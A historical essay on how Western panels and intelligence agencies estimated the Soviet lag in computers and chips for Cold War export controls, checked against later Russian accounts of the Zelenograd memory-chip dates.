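Officials who licensed exports had to decide how powerful a computer or how precise a chipmaking machine Western firms could sell to the Soviet Union. If the Soviets could already build an equivalent or buy one from a neutral country, an embargo would cost a Western firm a sale without denying the Soviets anything. Between 1976 and 1991, several groups of experts advised the US government on these questions, and most also estimated the Soviet lag.

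The intelligence agencies had only a small formal role. In the CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), director William Casey told the Senate intelligence committee that the agencies' one specific legal duty was to help the Commerce Department assess foreign availability. This meant judging whether the Soviets could get a controlled American product from another country. Other departments could ask the agencies for more help, but Casey thought they had not made the best use of it.

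### How a lag becomes a limit

CoCom's embargo list covered computers under Item 1565. In minutes that the CIA later released, the American delegate called on members to urgently improve the item's definition and gave them two studies in support. One relied especially on Soviet publications about computer production. The delegate considered this evidence very significant because the Soviets repeatedly admitted serious production problems.

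Officials could also compare speeds directly. The Carter administration blocked the sale of a $13 million American computer, the Cyber 76, to the Soviet Union. Time reported that it could perform up to 12 million operations per second, against 1.5 million for the most powerful Ryad. If American speeds doubled every two years, this eightfold difference put the Soviets six years behind. The sale would then have saved the buyer at least six years, unless Soviet computers were improving faster than American ones.

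By the 1980s, CoCom was limiting computer exports by processing data rate, roughly the number of bits a processor could handle each second. In July 1984 the members agreed to raise the limit by half, to 48 million. According to a press report, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, firms could probably now export some of IBM's 4300 mainframes, but DEC's VAX 11/782 might remain banned.

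If each operation handled one 32-bit number, the standard size on IBM mainframes and the Ryads, the new limit would equal 1.5 million operations per second, the speed *Time* had given for the top Ryad. The match is only rough, because CoCom's formula was more complicated and the Soviets had since delivered another large Ryad, the ES-1065. It also doesn't show how the members chose the limit, though they might well have set it near there if they wanted to stop restricting computers that the Soviets could already make. Such a limit would still not reflect whether Soviet factories could make them reliably and in quantity.

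American officials disagreed about what the limit meant. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a news article from January 1985, reports that Defense Department officials called it a "red line" above which CoCom effectively banned mainframe exports. Commerce Department officials considered it an informal threshold for closer scrutiny. Either way, a sale above it had to go through CoCom's exceptions procedure.

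Any fixed limit would soon be out of date. If the Soviets stayed six years behind while American speeds doubled every two years, Soviet speeds would double every two years as well. Six years after CoCom set a limit at the speed of the best Soviet computer, the Soviets would be building computers eight times as fast.

### Know-how before machines

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, argued that officials were spending too much effort on controlling exports of finished machines. J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments led the panel for the Pentagon. Its members included executives from McDonnell Douglas, General Electric and Perkin-Elmer, and officials from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the White House and the CIA. Subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which included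 chips. Another Texas Instruments executive chaired the solid-state group, and Gordon Moore of Intel was a member.

The panel wanted controls to protect American "lead time", but it published no estimate of that lead in years. It proposed that people working with a technology judge the lead, with help from the intelligence agencies. They would compare the American position with the buyer's current manufacturing practice and with how fast the buyer was advancing. This was close to asking for the forward-looking lag, which depends on the follower's future progress.

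A sale could itself speed up a country's progress. The panel sketched three rates of advance. The slowest was typical of a country with limited industry and research, the middle rate of a country with a good technical base and research support comparable to America's, and the fastest of a country with a reasonable base that Western firms were actively teaching. If an export included such teaching, an analyst who projected the country's past progress forward would overestimate the remaining American lead.

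The panel's advice depended on how the United States had gained its lead. If both countries were improving the same technology in small steps, the gap would gradually narrow despite any controls, because the follower would benefit from its own work and the general spread of knowledge. In that case, officials could approve an export once the buyer would gain little from it. If the lead came from a breakthrough, the panel advised them to refuse to release its key elements.

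The panel also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which a supplier hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching. Trade exhibits came last. Product sales without detailed operating and maintenance information also ranked low, because the panel thought taking a product apart rarely revealed how to make it. The ranking was admittedly arbitrary, but the four subcommittees had largely agreed on it.

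The panel therefore recommended tight control of design and manufacturing know-how and of "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialised machine that completes a production line. It wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and to judge products by what they could do rather than by how the buyer promised to use them. The government was receiving more than 200 licence requests a day, 20 to 25 of them for communist countries.

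The ranking is more credible because these executives knew from experience how companies pass on technology. But they also had an interest in the outcome, since their firms would find it easier to export products and stricter rules might stop competitors from selling manufacturing secrets. The panel complained that some companies were selling know-how that others in the same industry considered proprietary.

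### Lags by machine and by generation

OTA, which advised Congress, estimated the computer lag in its 1979 review of East–West trade. The review's chapter *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* took the following comparisons from a 1977 study by M. Cave. Each measures the time from the first commercial installation of an American computer to the first industrial production of a similar Soviet one.

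| American computer | Soviet computer | Soviet date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural-1 | 1955 | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural-4 | 1962 | 7 |
| IBM 1620 | Nairi-1 | 1964 | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 | 1966 | 4 |
| IBM System/360 | Ryad | 1972–73 | 6–8 |

OTA also gave lags of six, four and seven years for the first three generations of computers, and concluded that the lag had not diminished. The first-generation figure is doubtful because it comes from comparing a Soviet computer of 1952 with an American one of 1946, presumably ENIAC, which did not store its program in memory. Elsewhere in the chapter, OTA reported that the first Soviet stored-program computer appeared less than a year after its American counterpart. If that is the right comparison, the lag grew from less than a year to seven years.

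Assessments of the BESM-6 also depend on which IBM machine it is compared with. In *Comments on draft of Global Trends in Computer Technology* (1988), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy argued that the BESM-6 was out of date when it came out, because its memory held only about 32,000 words and IBM had just designed the System/360 to address far more. Cave had compared it with the older IBM 7094.

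To judge what an embargo could achieve, OTA ranked possible Soviet imports by how hard they would be to replace. Products that the Soviets could not make at any cost ranked highest, but OTA thought these were extremely rare. Most analysts believed that, with time and commitment, the Soviets could make almost anything they might otherwise import. Computers ranked fairly high because developing them at home would have been so expensive. An embargo on computers could therefore delay the Soviets but probably not stop them.

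OTA concluded that policy had to suit each industry, and did not propose a performance limit. It warned that American licensing was slower and stricter than that of other Western countries. By one estimate, American firms accounted for only $44 million of the $150 million in Western computer sales to the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1977, though some industry experts thought the published figures were too low. A limit that only the United States enforced would have left other Western suppliers free to sell.

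### Five to ten years

On 12–13 November 1986, a conference convened under the Director of Central Intelligence discussed what the spread of computers and telecommunications meant for the Soviet Union. Ivan Selin, chairman of American Management Systems, led the discussions. Participants included executives from AT&T and Martin Marietta, a State Department official, and Seymour Goodman, a University of Arizona professor who had published detailed studies of Soviet computing.

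In their May 1987 write-up of the conference, CIA staff cited a Soviet lag of five to ten years or more as what "Western experts generally hold", so the figure was a summary of opinion and not a new measurement. The participants also expected a lag of five to ten years in 1995. According to the CIA, they thought that Soviet dependence on Western technology might give the West some leverage, but only if the allies acted together.

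A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, gave nearly the same figure in 1987. Its members included John S. Foster Jr., who had directed research at the Pentagon, and Herbert Dwight of the laser company Spectra-Physics, who had served on one of Bucy's subcommittees. The panel's report, *Balancing the National Interest*, treated the economic health of the West as a goal of export policy alongside keeping military technology from the Soviets.

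In the National Academies' chapter *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a panel estimated that the Soviets were on average about five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap. The panel had reviewed intelligence on Soviet acquisitions and the Pentagon's table of 20 technologies, which gave no lags in years. It did not explain how it derived its figure from this evidence. It thought that Soviet reliance on outdated Western equipment might even have widened the lag, although the Pentagon's 1985 white paper had credited such equipment with narrowing the lag in microelectronics.

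The panel also found the methods and conclusions of a 1985 Pentagon study of the financial effects of lost technology unconvincing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, Pentagon studies estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that export controls denied it. The United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence.

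This panel, like Bucy's, thought that losing a few units of most products would matter little militarily. American companies had found that duplicating a product at a foreign subsidiary took great care and considerable time, even when the subsidiary had all the equipment and manufacturing details. Keystone equipment was the exception, because a few machines could help a factory make many others. This panel also wanted other countries to help enforce the controls, since many diversions took place outside the United States.

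In 1988, at the State Department's request, Goodman chaired a committee of the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, that considered computers specifically. Its study, *Global Trends in Computer Technology and Their Impact on Export Control*, again put the Soviet lag at about five to ten years in many computer technologies, according to *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports* (Reppert, 1988).

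Goodman had some direct evidence of the lag. Markoff (1988), *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, reports that visiting Soviet designers said they were only then designing prototype 32-bit microprocessors and that mass production was two years away. American firms had been producing such chips since 1984, so the lag would be about six years if the Soviets kept to their schedule. Goodman had visited the Soviet Union a month earlier and seen no evidence that it had developed its own 32-bit technology.

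The committee recommended lifting controls on "commodity" computers, at least in trade among CoCom countries, because these machines were cheap, plentiful and easy to carry. Manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which were not CoCom members, could already sell computers to the Soviet bloc. The committee wanted governments to concentrate on supercomputers, advanced chip production lines and computer-aided design systems.

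### Limits based on availability

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) put the Soviets "at least" five to ten years behind in most key technologies. The panel cited estimates by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also noted that the United States led in 15 of the 20 technologies on the Pentagon's list in 1990, up from 13 in 1986, while the Soviets had taken the lead in two.

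Some of this change came from revisions to the list. One of the new Soviet leads was in armour materials, which had no separate entry in 1986. The entry for power sources, one of the new American leads, had changed from mobile to pulsed power. The panel was more cautious about recent Soviet efforts to acquire technology, for which it had only anecdotal evidence. It also criticised officials for using Western weapons instead of Soviet ones to judge what Western technology the Soviets needed.

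A separate subpanel on computers, again under Goodman, proposed rules that barely depended on the lag. A computer would count as a commodity if it met six of eight tests. These included total world production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000, a volume of less than a cubic metre and manufacture in at least two countries outside CoCom. Personal computers based on Intel's 80286 chip qualified easily. CoCom had already removed many such products from its list in June 1990.

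Supercomputers were at the other extreme, and the subpanel thought governments could protect them with "high walls". Suppliers made only tens or hundreds of them, could trace each one and usually had to maintain it. But the subpanel considered fixed performance thresholds for them obsolete and wanted thresholds that rose with the technology. The price of one manufacturer's workstations fell from about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 to less than $750 in 1990.

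The National Academies subpanel also suggested that controls should expire automatically unless an agency objected. The period might be two years for products costing $4,000 or less and ten years for those costing $1 million or more. With a Soviet lag of five to ten years, the two-year rule would have lifted controls on cheap computers well before Soviet industry could make equivalents. The subpanel accepted this because it thought nobody could keep such products out of the Soviet Union anyway. It opposed automatic expiry for chipmaking equipment, which stayed useful longer and could help a country build its own industry.

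### How independent were the figures?

The four groups that gave a lag of five to ten years applied it to different things.

| Group | What the lag covered | Lag in years | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 conference | Information technologies | 5–10 or more | General opinion of Western experts |
| 1987 panel | Most dual-use technology | About 5–10 | The panel's reading of intelligence and Pentagon evidence |
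| 1988 committee | Many computer technologies | About 5–10 | The committee's own assessment |
| 1991 panel | Most key technologies | At least 5–10 | Pentagon and intelligence estimates |

Goodman links several of these reviews. He attended the conference and chaired both the 1988 committee and the 1991 computer subpanel. Seven of the subpanel's members had served on the 1988 committee, and they drew heavily on its report. OTA had also cited his 1979 article at the start of its discussion of computers. The main panels of 1987 and 1991 relied instead on the government's assessments.

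The four figures are therefore closer to two opinions, Goodman's and the government's, and these were not fully independent. The CIA's account of Western expert opinion came from a conference that included Goodman, and he could have read the government's published estimates. The agreement among the reviews so adds less support for the range than it seems to. The range may still be right, since most of the CIA's 1985 lags for particular kinds of computer equipment fall at least partly within it.

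The range was also too wide to base a performance limit on. If computer speeds doubled every two years, an official who knew only that the lag was between five and ten years could have set the limit almost six times too high or too low.

### One lag, two policies

The 1988 committee argued that diverting some Western technologies for use in production would "help the Soviets tremendously" because the lag was so large. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* argued that the Soviet military could turn a newly acquired technology into a working weapon in half the time the United States needed. On that view, even a lag of several years offered little protection once the Soviets had acquired the technology.

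A large lag could also be a reason to relax controls on ordinary products. A country far behind in manufacturing would struggle to copy an imported computer, so buying one would not enable it to build more. The 1987 National Academies panel also argued that the Western lead depended on continued innovation, which required healthy economies and an active exchange of technical information among Western countries. Controls that reduced Western firms' sales or slowed that exchange could shrink the lead they were meant to protect.

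The 1988 committee could support both policies because it distinguished between using a machine and using it to make other machines. A weapons laboratory might need only one imported computer, but a whole economy would need thousands. An imported chip production line could supply many users if the Soviets could run it well.

The distinction could be hard to apply. A VAX computer, for example, was a finished product, but the Soviets also valued it for designing chips. In 1983 the smuggler Richard Mueller tried to divert seven VAXes to the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

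The reviewers disagreed more about how well the Soviets could use Western technology than about how far behind they were. Bucy's panel believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had the clear goals, skilled people and supporting industry they needed to learn from Western firms. The 1987 panel put more weight on Soviet weakness in automated manufacturing and on managers' reluctance to adopt new methods. The low output of the Japanese-built memory plant in Yerevan supports the 1987 panel's view, though military factories with better staff and supplies may have done better.

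Western production equipment would probably have helped the Soviets most if it was much better than their own but their engineers could still run it. An import would have gained them little if they were only slightly behind, and if they were very far behind, they might have lacked the skills and materials to use it.

McCarthy thought the draft of the 1988 report assumed too much about future American policy towards the Soviet bloc. He wanted the report to be useful whether Washington decided to help the Soviets a little or, if nationalists forced Gorbachev out, to restrict exports more severely.

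## Soviet and Russian records of the same machines and chips

Former Soviet engineers and officials have published their own dates for many of the chips that the CIA tried to track, mostly since 1991. For memory chips, these dates put the Soviet lag in the late 1970s at about a year or less, compared with the CIA's estimate of three to five years.

Many of these accounts come from Zelenograd, a town near Moscow that the Soviet leadership made the country's centre for microelectronics in 1962. Research institutes there designed chips, and the experimental plants attached to them made the first batches. Memory chips were one of the main products of the Angstrem plant.

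### The dates for memory chips

Malashevich (2007) compared Angstrem's DRAMs with Intel's in a Russian electronics magazine, using dates from the plant's own history book. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* has the same dates for the two smallest chips and more detail about a later one. The last column of the table shows when each Soviet chip would have appeared if the CIA's estimate was right, which is three to five years after Intel's date.

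| DRAM capacity | Intel | Angstrem | Gap | Soviet date implied by the CIA's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 1974 | 1975 | About 1 year | 1977–79 |
| 16K | 1977 | Early 1978 | About 1 year | 1980–82 |
| 64K | 1979 | 1979 | None | 1982–84 |
| 256K | – | Experimental batches only, 1986–88 | – | – |
| 1M | – | Work began in 1983, but no plant could make it | – | – |

Neither history gives a Western date for the two largest chips, but American and Japanese firms were selling 256K chips in quantity by about 1985.

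The gaps in the table may be too short, because another manufacturer may have been ahead of Intel. The Soviet 16K chip, the K565RU3, followed a design by the American company Mostek, so a strict comparison would start from Mostek's date. The CPU Shack article lists as a source a Russian museum website that carries Malashevich's work, so the two histories are probably not independent.

The date for the 64K chip is the least certain. Malashevich writes that the two companies put it on the market almost simultaneously, but it is unclear what putting a chip on the market meant in a planned economy, and CPU Shack gives no date. According to Zeptobars' *K565RU5* (2013), most amateur computers of the late Soviet years and early 1990s used the 64K chip. Soviet factories therefore eventually made it in quantity, but perhaps not until years after 1979.

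The evidence for the 16K chip is better. According to a 1998 Zelenograd article quoted by Malashevich, American estimates of the Soviet lag in microelectronics fell from eight years in 1976 to two or two and a half in 1979. By then the Americans had examined several Soviet chips from serial production. Malashevich identifies these as the K587 microprocessor, designed in 1975, and the 16K memory chip of early 1978.

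The CIA's account supports part of this story, since it records that an American firm received a K587 in 1978. If the Americans also had a Soviet 16K chip by 1979, the Soviets had begun making it no more than two years after Intel. The CIA's estimate put the start of Soviet production in 1980 or later.

The fall from eight years to about two is harder to accept as a measurement of real change, because Soviet chipmakers would have had to make almost nine years' worth of American progress in three years. More likely, the estimate for 1976 was too high and the samples corrected it.

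### Pilot plants and serial factories

Angstrem's role explains much of the remaining conflict. It opened in 1963 as a pilot plant that developed manufacturing processes, made trial batches and then passed the processes to factories elsewhere in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. CPU Shack describes the 4K chip as in mass production by mid-1975, but other factories could have started making it years later.

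Victor Tsvetov was an engineer in Leningrad who ran a chip design bureau at the electronics company Svetlana for about 20 years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Victor Tsvetov* (2013), he said he thought the Soviets usually needed two or three years to get from a design to mass production, while the Americans needed perhaps half a year.

If Soviet designs were up to a year behind, as the Angstrem dates suggest, these delays would put mass production 1.5 to 3.5 years behind. Malashevich gives a wider range of zero to three years for the lag in developing all types of Zelenograd chip between 1964 and 1980. Adding the same delays to that range would put mass production 1.5 to 5.5 years behind, which covers the CIA's whole estimate. The calculation is rough because Tsvetov was mainly discussing the transistors of the 1960s.

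A bureau with a good design could not always produce it in quantity. In 1973 Tsvetov took over another Leningrad bureau, whose engineers had designed what he called an excellent calculator but could make only five or six a month. He blamed poor clean rooms and perhaps impure chemicals. He recalled that after he improved the manufacturing, the bureau made about 2,000 that year.

Sources also disagree about whether the first Soviet chips made by the planar process, the method used for nearly all later silicon chips, were in serial or pilot production in 1965. Malashevich's *Two Mistakes at the Dawn of Microelectronics* (2023) dates serial production to 1962 at the American firm Fairchild and to 1965 at Mikron, another Zelenograd plant, a lag of three years. Tsvetov put the lag in planar technology at three or four years. But the Soviet copies of Texas Instruments' SN51 series were only in pilot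 production in 1965 and did not reach full production for another four years.

The CIA still seems to have dated Soviet memory chips too late. Its analysts meant to date first production, so an early batch from Angstrem should have counted. But the catalogues and journals they relied on probably described a chip well after a pilot plant had begun to make it. A lag of three to five years was therefore probably too long an estimate for the first production of memory chips in the late 1970s, but about right for production in quantity.

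### The lag after 1979

Even the most favourable Russian accounts describe a lag that grew from about 1980. Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, attribute this partly to a shortage of factories. The serial-production plants could not meet the demand for chips, so the experimental plants had to make them in volume too. That left the experimental plants with less capacity to test new processes.

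By Angstrem's own dates, its DRAM development slowed sharply after the first three generations, which appeared within about four years. According to CPU Shack, work on the fourth, the 256K chip, began only in 1985. From 1986 to 1988 the plant made small batches, all marked as experimental, and very few of the chips worked. At least seven years therefore passed between the 64K chip and the first trial versions of the 256K chip.

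In autumn 1988 East Germany exhibited 256K and 1M memory chips in Moscow. At about that time the Soviets decided to put East German dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuit, into their own 256K packages. An analyst who trusted the markings on one of these chips would have wrongly concluded that the die was made in a Soviet factory.

The 1M chip got no further than a design. Malashevich writes that Angstrem's parent institute began work on it in 1983, which is puzzling because CPU Shack says the plant started on the simpler 256K chip two years later. The 1M chip required features about one micrometre wide, which the plant's clean rooms and equipment were not good enough to produce. The plant's director took his concerns to the electronics ministry, which took five years to decide on a new factory. Construction began in 1988, but the building still had no chipmaking equipment in 2007.

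These dates are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that the lag in microelectronics had roughly halved between the mid-1970s and 1985. By Angstrem's dates, the lag in memory chips was about one year in 1975, disappeared in 1979 and then grew. Even if the plant's date for its 4K chip is two or three years too early, the lag in 1975 was far less than the Pentagon's 10 to 12 years. The Russian and American accounts could both be right about the lag in 1985, but they differ on whether it had been growing or shrinking.

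Brykin (2021) writes in *Causes of Systemic Problems in the Development of Russia's Radio-Electronic and Electronic Industry* that the lag in various branches of electronics grew to 10–15 years and that the Soviets later reduced it to two to five. He dates neither figure precisely, but both seem to belong to the 1960s or early 1970s, before the Soviets had acquired much of the equipment that the Pentagon held responsible for narrowing the gap. The 10–15 year figure is weak evidence because it comes from an interview in a 2016 film about the electronics minister.

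Brykin also writes that American and Japanese factories producing for the civilian market had yields above 90%, while Soviet yields were close to 1–2%. On those figures, an American or Japanese factory would have got at least 45 times as many good chips from the same amount of silicon. He gives no source, and the Soviet figure may cover only chips good enough for military use. But very low yields would help to explain how the Soviet Union could develop a chip soon after the Americans and still make few of them.

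Working Soviet chips could also be worse than their Western counterparts. Angstrem's K573RF3 was a memory chip that users could erase with ultraviolet light and write again. According to CPU Shack, it lasted for only 10 rewrites, while early Intel chips of this kind lasted for 1,000. When part of a K573RF3 was faulty, Angstrem blocked that part and sold the chip with a half or a quarter of its intended capacity. Intel did something similar with at least one of its own memory chips.

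### Three microprocessors

Russian and American sources almost agree on when the Soviets first made the K580, but not on the date of the Intel chip it was based on. The CIA dated the 8080A to 1973, while CPU Shack dates Intel's launch of the 8080 to 1974. Using the later date alone reduces the CIA's estimate of the lag from five years to four.

A Zelenograd institute developed the K1801VE1, a 16-bit single-chip computer, in 1979. Malashevich calls it the culmination of the contest with the West and reports that a Soviet state commission found no foreign equivalent. Tsvetov said that his Leningrad bureau also had a 16-bit single-chip processor in 1979, but he considered it level with the American Texas Instruments 9940. If the 9940 was already available, the commission was probably wrong.

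Both claims are consistent with the CIA's finding that by 1984 the Soviets had single-chip 16-bit processors but were making them only in low volume. If the 1979 date is right, the Soviets were still not making such chips in quantity five years after developing one. An estimate of the lag based on the design date would not include that delay.

### How far to trust the engineers

Malashevich had a personal stake in this history. *55 Years of the Innovative Microelectronics Centre in Zelenograd* (Malashevich, 2017) lists his posts coordinating microprocessor development for the electronics ministry from 1979 to 1991. He later worked for Angstrem. He wrote his 2007 article to rebut an American book that gave two American defectors much of the credit for creating Zelenograd.

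One of his stories is much more favorable to Soviet technology in the later English version than in the 2007 article. In the early 1970s, the head of a Zelenograd institute showed Motorola some Soviet counterparts of its MC10000 chips. In the 2007 article, Motorola's specialists acknowledge that the Soviet chips were faster and that the Soviets had "good technology". In the English version, they have to admit that Soviet technology was better than their own. A poor translation may explain the difference.

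Malashevich also favours Alexander Shokin, a minister he admired, who ran the electronics ministry until 1985. He associates Shokin with the industry's rise and his successor, Vladislav Kolesnikov, with its decline. But he dates the growing lag from about 1980, five years before Shokin left office. Kolesnikov was first deputy for part of those five years, which explains some of the decline, but Shokin was still responsible as minister.

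Tsvetov also had a grievance, because the ministry cancelled a family of microcomputers that his bureau had spent about six years developing. The ministry wanted all Soviet designers to use DEC's instruction set. Tsvetov called the cancellation the main pain of his life. His claim that the bureau had caught up with Texas Instruments makes the cancellation look worse, and he was recalling these events more than 30 years later.

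Malashevich and Tsvetov are more credible when they admit Soviet weaknesses than when they boast, because neither had an obvious reason to invent the weaknesses and the CIA had found them too. Malashevich concedes that the Soviets were far behind in the volume of chips they made and that the lag in development grew after 1980. Tsvetov, though proud of his designs, accepted that the Soviets took several times as long to put a chip into mass production.

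### Production of whole computers

Brykin reports that three ministries made 291,300 personal computers, 29,400 SM minicomputers and 4,200 Ryad mainframes in the first three and a half years of the 1986–90 plan. The minicomputers and mainframes came to a little over half of the planned totals, but the personal computers reached only 26.3%.

That percentage implies a plan for about 1.1 million personal computers, the same number that Wellman reported in 1989 as the Soviet target for 1990. So Western analysts seem to have known the plan accurately. But if they had used it to estimate how many computers the Soviets would actually have, they would have greatly underestimated the lag.

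The real total may have been much higher than Brykin's because he leaves out the electronics ministry, which, according to Malashevich, made more personal computers than all the other ministries combined. If that was true in those years, the Soviet total was more than 580,000. Brykin's source is also doubtful because the government decree he cites dates from January 1986 and could not have recorded later production.

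The mainframe figure works out at 1,200 a year, less than twice the 700 that the CIA counted for 1975. The CIA's analysts are therefore unlikely to have missed a much larger industry, though the comparison does not confirm their count.

Brykin also writes that by the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union ranked third in the world in volume of electronics production. This is compatible with Malashevich's admission that chip production was low, because the third-ranked country could still have been far behind the second.

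Brykin is less reliable when he compares computers. He writes that in December 1967 Soviet officials chose to copy IBM's System/360 and System/370, and that these were inferior to the Soviet BESM-6. IBM did not deliver the System/370 until about 1970, so the officials could hardly have chosen it in 1967. OTA's comparison put the BESM-6 four years behind the IBM 7094, which was older than either IBM family.

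### What Soviet officials believed at the time

Soviet officials made their own estimates of the lag. In early 1965 a new institute in Zelenograd compared Soviet and foreign microelectronics and concluded that Soviet laboratories had started work 10 years late, in 1959–60 rather than about 1950. Other Zelenograd organisations received copies of the comparison, and Malashevich thinks their readers accepted the figure because it came from an official document.

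Malashevich argues that the figure was wrong. Nobody was making integrated circuits in 1950, and Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments began the work that led to his first one in 1958. Malashevich blames the error on the institute's inexperience, since it was only about a year old and had very little information.

He puts the initial lag at zero, but he gets that figure by applying different standards to the two sides. He rejects a British engineer's 1952 proposal for an integrated device because nobody had made it work, yet he dates the Soviet start to 1958, when a professor in Taganrog drew up a research plan. If only actual circuits count, the lag was three years, since Kilby had a prototype in 1958 and the Taganrog institute had a working circuit in 1961. In 2007 Malashevich also credited engineers in Riga with samples in 1959, which would reduce the lag to one year.

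Soviet officials could present the same industry as a triumph or a failure, depending on what they needed. On 4 May 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited a Leningrad design bureau, where engineers showed him a desktop computer and a radio small enough to fit in his ear. Shokin, who then headed the state committee for electronics, wanted Khrushchev's support for the new centre at Zelenograd. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alexander Shokin* (2013), Shokin's son, also named Alexander, said he believed his father had planned the show. He left open whether the computer worked.

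Two months later, on 9 July, the government's economic planners received a memo describing the state of electronics as unsatisfactory. Brykin quotes it from N. S. Simonov's history of the industry. According to the memo, the committee could not even equip its own development projects, and construction of important institutes and plants either had not begun or was two to three years behind schedule. The leadership approved the Zelenograd centre on 8 August. Both the show and the memo helped make the case for more money, so neither is a reliable basis for estimating the lag.

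Historians cannot yet check the full account against the archives. The younger Shokin said in 2012 that the government had never published the decree founding the centre, and Brykin wrote in 2021 that the decree was still secret.

Zelenograd's managers were asking for money again in 1978, close to the time when Malashevich believes they had caught up with the United States. According to Brykin, they drafted a programme to re-equip the industry, but Viktor Grishin, the head of the Moscow party organisation, opposed it in the Politburo. The leadership approved a much smaller version several years later. The managers may have overstated their needs, but they evidently did not expect to keep up with the Americans using the equipment they had.

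Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was far more pessimistic in 1983, according to the American journalist Leslie Gelb. Gelb recalled in the *New York Times* in 1992 that Ogarkov had told him the Soviets would not match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two, because modern weapons depended on computers. Ogarkov said that American children played with computers, while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have them in every office. He thought catching up would take an economic revolution, and doubted whether that was possible without a political one.

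Ogarkov was describing a future lag, much longer than the CIA's figures for chips. His remark does not contradict Angstrem's dates, because he was talking about weapons and the wide use of computers, not about when a pilot plant first made a memory chip. He also wanted the Soviet Union to invest more in advanced conventional weapons, which gave him a reason to stress its weakness. Gelb wrote after the Soviet collapse, when such a remark would have seemed prophetic. Still, a Soviet marshal had little to gain from telling an American journalist that his country was weak, so the remark is more believable than a similar complaint to the Politburo would have been.

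## How the forecasts turned out

Marshal Ogarkov's forecast of "a generation or two" was too vague to check. American analysts in the 1980s made more specific predictions about when the Soviets would make particular machines, how long the lag would be and whether it would grow. They were most reliable on whether the lag would grow and least reliable on how fast.

| Date of forecast | What the analysts expected | Outcome |
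|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | In the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using mainframes comparable to Western models of the early 1970s | Too pessimistic about new models, plausible for machines in use |
| 1983 | The overall gap in military technology would narrow further | Doubtful |
| 1983 | Soviet microelectronics and computers would probably not keep up | Largely right |
| March 1985 | The American lead in computing would grow by one to three years by 1986 | Too high |
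| March 1985 | The first Soviet supercomputer would come in 1985 at the earliest | Probably right, but unlikely to be wrong |
| March 1985 | The first Soviet 32-bit minicomputer would come by the end of 1985 | Unconfirmed |
| March 1985 | The Soviets would not produce 256K memory chips until the late 1980s | Right |
| November 1986 | The Soviets would still be five to ten years behind in 1995 | On course in 1991, untestable after that |

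### When particular machines would appear

The CIA did not expect the Soviets to put 256K memory chips into production until the late 1980s. If anything, this forecast was too optimistic about Soviet progress, because the Angstrem plant in Zelenograd was still making only experimental batches in 1988.

The supercomputer forecast was much safer. It would be wrong only if the Soviets had built a supercomputer before 1985, and the CIA already had evidence that the Elbrus-2 was not ready. At the end of the same paper, the analysts made a riskier prediction, that the Soviets would probably build their first supercomputer within three years, by early 1988. A machine delivered in 1988 would have been 12 years behind the Cray-1.

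*Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott, 1993), a study of Soviet high-performance computing, describes a "long road from conception to production" for the Elbrus. Several Soviet designers helped Wolcott, including Vsevolod Burtsev, who created the Elbrus-1. In April 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was still calling supercomputer development a top priority for science and the economy, according to *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*. This suggests that Soviet scientists did not have enough machines like the Elbrus-2, though it does not mean that the Elbrus-2 was unfinished.

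Besides the Elbrus, Wolcott covers many other projects from the late 1970s and early 1980s, including one nicknamed the "Red Cray". An analyst who followed only the Elbrus could have missed a rival.

Even an exact delivery date for the Elbrus-2 would not show that the Soviets had matched the Cray-1. The CIA reported that Western engineers expected poor disk drives to severely hamper Soviet computers running faster than about five million operations per second. The Soviets planned for the Elbrus-2 to run at 20 times that speed, so even if it was delivered on time, it might have spent much of its time waiting for data.

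The agency worded its forecast for a 32-bit minicomputer in three ways, so readers could come away with different deadlines and degrees of confidence. It wrote in one passage that the Soviets "may" have the machine by the end of 1985, in another that they "will", and in a third that they would "probably" build it within three years.

The analysts admitted they had very little information. An East European scientist had said in 1981 that the Soviets were developing a minicomputer that could run software for DEC's VAX. The analysts estimated the date from what the Soviets had managed in the past. They expected the Soviets to copy the VAX-11/750 rather than the original VAX-11/780, because the 11/750's processor used four circuit boards and the 11/780's used 23. Copying the 11/750 would have made the forecast easier to meet. It would also have made the lag look shorter, because the 11/750 was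 the later model.

The available evidence neither supports the 1985 date nor rules it out. Soviet designers were still working on prototype 32-bit microprocessors in 1988, but a minicomputer did not need one. DEC had built the first VAX from many simpler chips, and the Soviets could have done the same.

### How much the lag would grow

The boldest forecast of 1985, made by the CIA, was that the American lead would grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies by 1986. The agency's analysts had stopped collecting information in November 1984, so they were forecasting about two years ahead at most.

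The backward-looking lag cannot grow by more than one year per year. An increase of three years by the end of 1986 was therefore impossible, and an increase of two years would have required Soviet progress to stop almost completely in every field.

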